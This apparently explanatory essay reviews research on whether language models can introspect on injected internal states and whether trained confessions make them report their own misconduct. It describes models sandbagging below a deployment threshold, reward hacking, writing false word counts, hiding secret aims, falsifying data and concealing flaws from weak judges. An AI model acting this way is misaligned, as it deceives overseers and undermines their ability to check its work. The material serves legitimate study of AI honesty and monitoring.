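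Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting a different word had less effect than injecting the word in the reply. Injecting the reply's word later, when Claude was asked whether it had meant to say it, did not have the same effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest change, though many of the other models showed some.

The way language models work leaves open whether a self-report ever uses activations from earlier in a conversation. This experiment is direct evidence that it can, since only those activations differed between the trials in which Claude said it hadn't meant the word and those in which it said it had. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in the transcript with the word it was about to say. Another possibility is that the injection gave the sentence an association with bread, so that the word seemed reasonable when Claude looked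 back. Claude could still copy out the sentence, but the injection may have changed what the sentence meant to it. On either account, Claude's answer depends on activations that a reader of the transcript can't see.

The same experiment shows how such an answer can mislead. Claude said it had meant to use a word that was there because of a researcher's intervention, and it explained why it had chosen the word. Its activations influenced whether it said "I meant that", but it made up the reason, much as shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study made up reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

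The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect on this test. The two abilities therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms, and a model that is good at one kind of self-report may be poor at another.

### Noticing that something changed

Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, so other groups have repeated the main experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the 80 trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

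Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, they might be expected to make related guesses instead, such as "fire" for "volcanoes".

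Lederman and Mahowald then stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question. It detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at middle and later layers. When steering continued throughout the reply, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and right ones after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model probably first detects that something is unusual, and continued steering sometimes causes the right word to appear later in its reply. If so, naming the concept correctly is a side effect of steering, and only the initial "yes" could be introspection.

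That "yes" is less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. At one of the more favourable settings, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At those layers it still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these claims. But the right baseline is how often an injected model says "yes" to a similar question when the true answer is "no", and the advantage over that baseline is much smaller. Lindsey's unrelated questions revealed no such bias, possibly because they did not resemble the injection prompt.

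### Why the default answer is no

A model can deny an injection while its activations show signs of it. Researchers can detect these signs with a *logit lens*, which uses the activations at an intermediate layer to calculate which next word the model would favour if it stopped there. Lederman and Mahowald applied it to trials in which the models had said no. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection, but it fell before the final layer. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections lowered this ratio.

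Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only during the first turn and asked about the injection in the second, so the model had to rely on activations stored from the first turn. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model hardly ever reported the injection by default, though it could be detected with the logit lens. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

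Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, traced the denial to post-training. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. They also examined OLMo, an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Training OLMo to imitate good replies was not enough for it to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, which it began to do only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

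Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations improved detection of concepts outside the vector's training set by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. A model can therefore answer "no" out of a trained habit of denial even when its activations contain usable information about the injection.

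### The components involved

Macar and colleagues looked for the *features* in Gemma that produce the answer. Features are patterns in the activations that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One group, called gates, promotes the answer "no" and is most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features each respond to some kind of disturbance and weaken the gates. When enough of them respond, the gates are too weak to keep the model from answering "yes".

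To test this, the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to the values they would have had without it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injected values without injecting a concept, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Detection varied widely by concept, though. The model detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments".

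In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate an injected concept instead of asking yes-or-no questions. They showed smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one word or at none, and asked the models to give the altered word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models identified the altered word in 44–66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

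False alarms varied much more than these averages suggest. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. In the rest, it reported a change that had not happened. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in preliminary tests.

Zou and colleagues identified 32 attention heads in each model that affected whether the model reported any change. One or two other heads, in a later layer, affected which place it reported. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one place with the second group's outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the place that matched the second group's outputs. But resetting the first group often made the model answer "none", even though the information about the place was still available.

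Both studies therefore find one mechanism that determines whether the model reports a change and another that determines what it reports, much as Lederman and Mahowald inferred from replies alone. The two studies' results differ on where the first mechanism is. Macar and colleagues found that switching off whole layers of attention hardly affected detection, while Zou and colleagues located the first mechanism in attention heads. Both findings could be right, since the models and tasks differed, but neither study has found a general mechanism for introspection.

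### Tampering or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this yet amounts to introspection in a strong sense. They require that the model have privileged access, so that nobody could get the right answer from the input alone, and that its report come from a representation *about* another of its states. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be very reliable even though it represents nothing about its own processing.

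They first examined a related kind of experiment that seems to fail the first requirement. Li Ji-An and colleagues had given a model sentences describing good and bad deeds, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. Li's team labelled each sentence by whether the model's activations were high or low along a given direction. After seeing labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences, apparently by detecting its own activations.

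Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. The classifier predicted labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations at least as well as the model did. When the researchers instead based the labels on a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Tracking an arbitrary direction may not be useful to any model, so this failure doesn't prove that models lack access to more important internal states. But the classifier's success shows that the original result could be achieved without access to internal states.

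They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where models predicted how strongly they held competing beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. A classifier that saw only two of the names involved reached 50–57% accuracy, depending on the model and belief, while the models themselves had reached 42–54%.

Concept injection meets the first requirement, because the input is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, the activations are altered in exactly the trials where something is odd, so a model could report an injection after noticing only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. A model that can detect tampering should not report any in these trials. Gemma 3 27B reported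 an injection in 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of those with the odd prompt.

They then told the models about all three possibilities and asked which had occurred. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
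| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there had been an injection, Llama was almost as likely to name the prompt as the cause. With the other wording, its accuracy was near chance and it mostly chose "injected thought". Every model that had passed the simpler test failed this one.

The table gives some evidence that Llama can recognise an injected thought. If all three conditions are equally common, an answer of "injected thought" is right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The 58% is probably somewhat high, because the figure for real injections comes from the settings where the model did best. An answer of "manipulated prompt" is right only 32% of the time, although the manipulation was in the text Llama read. Since Llama can't recognise a prompt that repeatedly tells it to talk about sushi, it is bad at this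 task for reasons that have little to do with introspection.

The model may also have had difficulty distinguishing the injections from text because of the layers where they were made. In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues got the best results by injecting at very early layers, such as layer 2 of Llama's 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best two thirds of the way through the model. An injection at a very early layer is probably much like changing the words in the input.

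### Replies to the objection

Zou and colleagues count noticing an unusual internal state as introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the state causes the report by an internal route and the report isn't a direct translation of the state into words. They also ran a control relevant to the confusion with text, in which they replaced one of the ten candidate words with the concept word itself. The models seldom picked out that word as altered, so in this task they were not reporting just any word that looked out of place.

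Macar and colleagues tested whether some injections merely happen to push the model towards "yes". If a single direction did this, adding a given vector might trigger detection, but subtracting it should not. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and steered from one towards the other, then in reverse. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. The mechanism is therefore more complicated than one push towards "yes", but it could still be an anomaly detector.

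A model may also be able to locate an injection with little ability to inspect itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. In a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the probe was right 98.3% of the time after a small fraction of training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of the main training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before any training, with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. A strong injection evidently produces detectable changes in almost any network of this design, and a model can learn to use them without being able to inspect anything else about itself. The model's score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved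 the injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. For someone who wants to rely on a self-check, Singh and colleagues' experiment matters more than their second requirement. A crude self-check would be useful if it responded to altered activations, whether or not it represented anything about the model. But if it responds just as readily to odd prompts, a positive result doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model. In a December 2026 review of this research, Shiller calls the results messy, which seems fair given how much they depend on the layer, the wording and the concept.

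### Pain states that go unreported

Injecting the concept "bread" changes little except what the model talks about. It would be more important for a model to report a state that makes it do harm. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. When they amplified this direction, fine-tuned models became much more likely to press a button that would delete a user's photographs. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, asked whether models can say when the direction is active.

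Ferrara injected the concept of pain into the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn what had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, an injection with no emotional content, or nothing. The injection also changed the wording of their answers, so Ferrara asked the same question about the same transcripts without any injection to measure how much the models could infer from their own words. He repeated the test with sadness and fear, three wordings of the question and four injection strengths.

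In 106 of the 108 combinations for the smaller models, the injection never led to a correct report that the text alone did not. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the injection active while the model answered made little difference at about the strength used in the original study, and the model named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

The state had not faded by the time of the question, since a probe applied just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. After training on 80 of the tasks, the models correctly reported the injected state on nearly all of the other 40, although the transcripts were identical in every condition. The information was therefore available where the answer was formed, but it did not affect the answer without this training.

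Injecting the pain direction affected behaviour. When the larger Qwen could either delete a user's photographs or switch on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and in 29% under the sadness direction. In a similar test, the smaller Qwen named pain after a harmful choice in 5.8% of trials when the injection was active and in 15.2% when it had only the transcript.

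Models also recognised pain more often when they read the answers without an injection. Ferrara took answers written under a strong injection and showed them to the same models, uninjected, as passages by someone else. The models recognised pain in 15–79% of these answers, depending on the version of the model. The version that reached 79% named its own pain 2.2% of the time when injected. A user worried about such a model would learn more by pasting its answers into a new conversation than by asking it how it was.

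"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state. When Llama completed sentences beginning "I feel" under this injection, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never mentioned physical pain. That could explain why the model didn't choose "pain" from a list, but not why "nothing" was by far the most common answer from the unmodified models. The experiment gives evidence that the models failed to report a state that had consequences, but no evidence that they suffered.

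A trained habit of denying feelings might explain the "nothing" answers, as it seemed to explain some of Gemma's missed injections. Ferrara tested this with a version of the smaller Qwen that the original researchers had trained not to make such denials. Under one wording, it reported a pattern with no emotional character instead of answering "nothing". It did so in 90–96% of trials, including those without an injection, so the new answer was uninformative too.

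These are fairly small models from 2024, and Claude may be better at noticing such states, but it also notices some better than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude also distinguishes internal patterns the model can report from those it cannot. A model's success at noticing one kind of state is therefore weak evidence that it can notice another.

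### When nobody has injected anything

In an ordinary conversation, the text produces the model's internal states. This makes the states harder to study, because the model could report them correctly just by reading the text. When Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, its activations represented aquariums. But if he had then asked Claude what it was thinking about, Claude could have answered from the instruction alone. Researchers inject concepts into the activations so that the text doesn't reveal the state.

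Natural changes in a model's state may be harder for it to notice than an injected concept. An injected concept arrives suddenly and doesn't fit the conversation, and the evidence suggests that models respond to this mismatch. A state that builds up over a long conversation produces no such mismatch. By the second week of Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT, the text contained thousands of enthusiastic words about his discovery. Activations reflecting that enthusiasm would have matched the text, so a mechanism that detects mismatches would not have picked them up.

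Users also tend to ask questions like "Is everything still on track?", which don't describe the possible fault in advance as the prompts that worked in the laboratory did. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, Claude said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and in 42% with one. Only two of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that Claude had noticed the concept. Macar and colleagues also found fewer detections and more false alarms when their prompt didn't mention injections.

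Even at the success rate measured in the laboratory, a model's report that nothing is wrong would be very weak evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 conversations have gone wrong, and that the model notices 20% of these and never raises a false alarm. It would report trouble in only four conversations. Those reports would deserve to be taken seriously, but 16 of the other 96 conversations would also have gone wrong. When the model said nothing was wrong, the chance of trouble would therefore fall only from 20% to about 17%.

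The inserted-reply test comes closest to a real self-check because it concerns something the model said earlier. If Lindsey is right that the model compares its reply with what it had been about to say, it can recognise a reply that someone else inserted. But a reply distorted by flattery would pass this check, because the user's enthusiasm would have influenced both what the model was about to say and what it said. The two would match, and the model could truthfully answer that it had intended the reply.

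## Training models to admit broken instructions

Training can get a model to report information it would otherwise omit, as it did with Ferrara's injected states. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do the same for ordinary misconduct, such as ignoring an instruction or cheating on a test. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its answer, a separate report on how well the answer followed the model's instructions.

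### From prompt to confession

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and judges whether the answer followed each. It also notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

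In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put a number in brackets after each sentence, as though it had counted the words. In OpenAI's English translation, the third sentence has 20 words and ends with "(12)".

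The confession covered each instruction in turn. It listed the descriptions of the sport and the chef's first impressions as done, and cited the relevant sentences. It marked the word counts as failed because the answer had labelled its sentences as having 12 or 18 words, but the first did not appear to have 12. The confession would have corrected a user who trusted the labels in the letter.

The model needed only the transcript to make this confession, and anyone could have counted the words there. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that the model also has its activations from writing the answer, from which it might learn more than an outsider could. They had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Without that comparison, a good confession is evidence that the model is candid,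 but not that it has privileged access to its own state. Models are also lenient towards their own work, which could even make them worse than an outsider at judging it.

### What the 4.4% figure counts

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of its answers. This percentage counts all answers, including those that broke nothing, so the share of violations that the model concealed or overlooked is higher. That share would be about 9% if half of the answers broke an instruction, and 44% if only a tenth did.

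The figure also doesn't measure false confessions. A model that confessed after every answer would score a perfect 0%. OpenAI says confessions are usually accurate and their errors tend to come from honest confusion.

### How rewards distort a self-report

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Suppose the model earns one point for writing a program that exploits a flaw in a test, but nothing if it adds a note admitting the trick. Training will teach the model to leave out the note, even if nobody intended to discourage honesty.

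Giving the confession its own reward removes this penalty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward its answer earned and gets a second one for admitting it. But the same weights produce both outputs, so training the confession can still change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to report honestly. The adapter is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training it cannot change the answers.

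Removing the penalty for admissions does not by itself make them true. The confession is rewarded by a judge, another model that usually has no independent record of whether the answer broke an instruction, so a false confession can earn the reward if it convinces the judge. Models already learn to write answers that only look right to a judge, which is known as *reward hacking*, and they might learn to do the same with confessions.

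Barak and colleagues argue that the truth is usually the easiest report to support. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so training favours fooling them. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But an honest confession only has to point to the lines of code that cheat, and the judge can check those lines instead of searching the whole program for faults. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they get more reward on average than false denials.

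OpenAI tested this on word-count tasks, using a weak judge that was bad at counting to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to add false word counts, and the judge caught fewer and fewer bad answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to follow the word counts. According to Barak and colleagues, accuracy was also high when the answer had met the word counts, so the model had not simply learned to confess every time.

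A judge too weak to grade the answers could therefore still reward honest reports about them. It is less certain how much the confession reward contributed, because the researchers did not repeat the training on this task without it. Practising a trick may also make a model better at recognising it, even without a reward for reporting it.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

A miscounted sentence is a favourable case for rewarding honesty, because a judge can confirm the error once someone points it out. Critics doubt that the argument extends to cases in which the judge is consistently wrong. Random mistakes do limited harm, since a judge that rejects one true admission in ten still rewards the other nine. But if the judge always regards a certain insecure function as safe, a model loses reward every time it admits the function is insecure and earns reward by reporting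 no problems.

Training on such a judge teaches the model to give reports the judge will accept. Those reports are true wherever the judge is right, so tests on questions the judge can settle would not show whether the model had learned to report the truth or just what the judge will accept.

Subtle misconduct creates a similar problem even if the judge has no fixed false belief. Suppose the judge would find a hidden flaw on its own in 1% of cases, but would misunderstand a true admission of the flaw and reject the report in 5%. The model would then be rewarded 99% of the time if it kept quiet about the flaw and 95% of the time if it admitted it. It could hide the flaw more convincingly by confessing a few minor faults.

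In OpenAI's favour, a model can't always tell which denials will get past the judge. Admitting the fault may be safer when it is unsure, and a habit learned on detectable faults might carry over to others. Barak and colleagues expect the most blatant and deliberate misconduct to be the easiest to confess convincingly. Their argument is plausible for a program that cheats its tests, but much weaker for a report on whether an essay was balanced, because an admission there may be no easier to verify than a denial.

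### More honest or more thorough

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Given the kind of misconduct to look for in each test, a separate judge sorted the confessions into five categories, ranging from a clear admission that the misconduct had broken an instruction to a claim that it had not happened. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most of its confessions were already correct before training. When it had misbehaved, clear admissions became more common, mostly replacing confessions that expressed uncertainty about whether the misconduct had taken place.

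Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose group has tried similar training, doubts that this improvement comes from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and when OpenAI's researchers examined its failures, they found no deliberate omissions. The tests tempted the model to misbehave but may have put little pressure on it to lie afterwards. Marks guesses that the training made the confessions more thorough, and the shift from "unsure" to "admitted" seems to support this. More thorough confessions help developers find faults, but they give little reassurance about a model that has a motive to hide something.

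In one test, which concerned *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, fewer of the model's confessions counted as clear admissions after training than before. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay below the threshold.

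The model thus described what it did but not why, just as models often failed to mention the hints that swayed their exam answers. Barak and colleagues found a related weakness when they had another model look for influences such as hints. In many cases, that model detected them less well from the confession than from the first model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer every question in the report truthfully and still not mention something nobody thought to ask about.

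### From factual mistakes to hidden aims

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested whether honesty about small matters carries over to larger ones. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a school-level factual question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly. They call this training *self-report fine-tuning*.

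Next, the researchers gave the model longer tasks with a secret aim in the system prompt. In one, it tutored a user while trying to send them a suspicious link, under instructions to keep this confidential. Afterwards, they asked it to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it did not. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. The trained model admitted to them almost every time, and falsely claimed to have them in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Training raised the F1 score from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none for the original model.

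This is a large generalization from training on honesty about quiz answers. But the aims were in the system prompt, so the model could report them without any knowledge of its internal state. Li and colleagues also asked the trained model about conversations that the original GPT-4.1 had conducted. It detected hidden aims only slightly less well than in its own conversations, though it recovered fewer details. The model achieved its secret aim in 45–100% of attempts, depending on the task, but it admitted to having the aim whether or not it had succeeded, so the admissions don't show what it did.

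Some of the admissions may have occurred because the trained model was less likely to follow the system prompt. When a system prompt and a user gave conflicting instructions, the original model followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. The system prompt told the model to keep secrets, so a model that ignores such instructions more often will keep fewer of them. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

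Oddly, the effect depended on training the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. When the researchers put the wrong answers in the text and trained the model only to admit them, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. The original model already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that figure to 72%. The full training therefore seems to have created a tendency to mislead and corrected it at the same time.

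Marks argues that training a model to tell the truth makes it more honest elsewhere only if it would otherwise have lied in the training examples, which is a main reason for Marks's caution about such results. A developer could therefore add thousands of easy, truthful self-reports to a model's training and barely change what it says under pressure.

### Confessing to whatever is suggested

Pressure to confess can also produce false confessions. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the model a decoy, an innocent second aim that it could mention if questioned. They used Claude Sonnet 4 without self-report fine-tuning and began its reply with words like "My secret objective is". Without a decoy, it revealed every detail of the real aim. With one, it named the decoy in 97–100% of trials, often with invented details, and revealed much less of the real aim in three of the four tasks. GPT-4.1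 with self-report fine-tuning mentioned the decoy in only 10–32% of trials. Starting a model's confession for it ensures that it confesses to something, but what it confesses to depends heavily on what the text suggests.

Models can also give false reports about behaviour that does not appear in the text. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one known habit each, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that made these copies describe their habits, and applied it to models it had not been trained on. With the adapter, 50 of 56 models that had been trained not to admit their hidden habits described them correctly at least once. A conversation that only asks a model about its unusual behaviour does not contain the answer, so the adapter must have drawn on what the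 model had learned.

Requiring a correct description only "at least once" is a generous standard, because an auditor also has to tell the correct description apart from the wrong ones. In a test on two sandbagging models, 33.0% of responses with the adapter claimed some form of sandbagging, as did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that had other faults but did not sandbag.

Another model had learned 52 habits that exploited flaws in the system scoring its replies. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. As with sandbagging, the model could describe much of its behaviour, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the hidden aim behind all the habits.

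### Asking for a report without special training

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested whether giving a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a form to fill in would be enough to get confessions from it. The model read 100 records of an AI agent's work in which a search had never returned its results, then answered a question that only those results could settle. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing, and the model said yes for all 110 records, so it could detect the problem.

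The model's ordinary answers still did not mention the missing results in 73 of the 100 cases. Rocchia then had the model add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 cases, the model wrote in the record that nothing was unresolved. In the other 30, it mentioned the missing results in both the record and the answer, so the record added no information that the answer had left out.

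Adding "Be honest in your response." to the request cut the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9. But most of the answers that did mention the missing results did so only as a caveat, and still relied on the outdated results.

Rocchia's experiment tests confessions only indirectly, because the model was not specially trained to write the record, wrote it in the same reply as the answer, and had not done the recorded work itself. It still shows that a model can correctly identify a problem when asked about it directly, yet declare on a form that nothing is wrong. A user who wants to know about a particular fault is therefore better off asking about it directly.

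OpenAI's newer models misreport their work less often in ordinary replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims to have checked something the model never checked. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such misrepresentations four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower rates to changes throughout its training, so the comparison can't show what confession training would contribute.

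Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra still repeated false claims in response to some follow-up questions. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct. This makes a trained self-report more valuable if it works, and in OpenAI's earlier work, confessions remained effective when the model had answered without writing out any reasoning.

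### Mistakes the model doesn't recognise

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe for children will recommend it and then honestly report that its advice was accurate. More training in honesty would not change that report, because the model lacks the information that the medicine is unsafe.

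Li and colleagues found that training a model to make admissions beyond its knowledge can backfire. They collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. Training the model to call its usual answer false and the correct one true eliminated most of the improvement in admitting hidden aims. Training it to say the opposite restored much of that improvement. The training apparently carried over to other situations by teaching the model a habit of saying what it took to be true. A judge that knows more than the model could therefore weaken this habit by rewarding only admissions that are correct.

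Confession training might have helped with ChatGPT's false claim to Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, since an honest confession could have disclosed that the claim was unsupported. OpenAI could have requested that confession, but Brooks could not, because the company's format requires a system message. The training would have been less likely to help with the mathematics, because if the model had assessed Brooks's theory as sound, it would have had no mistake to report.
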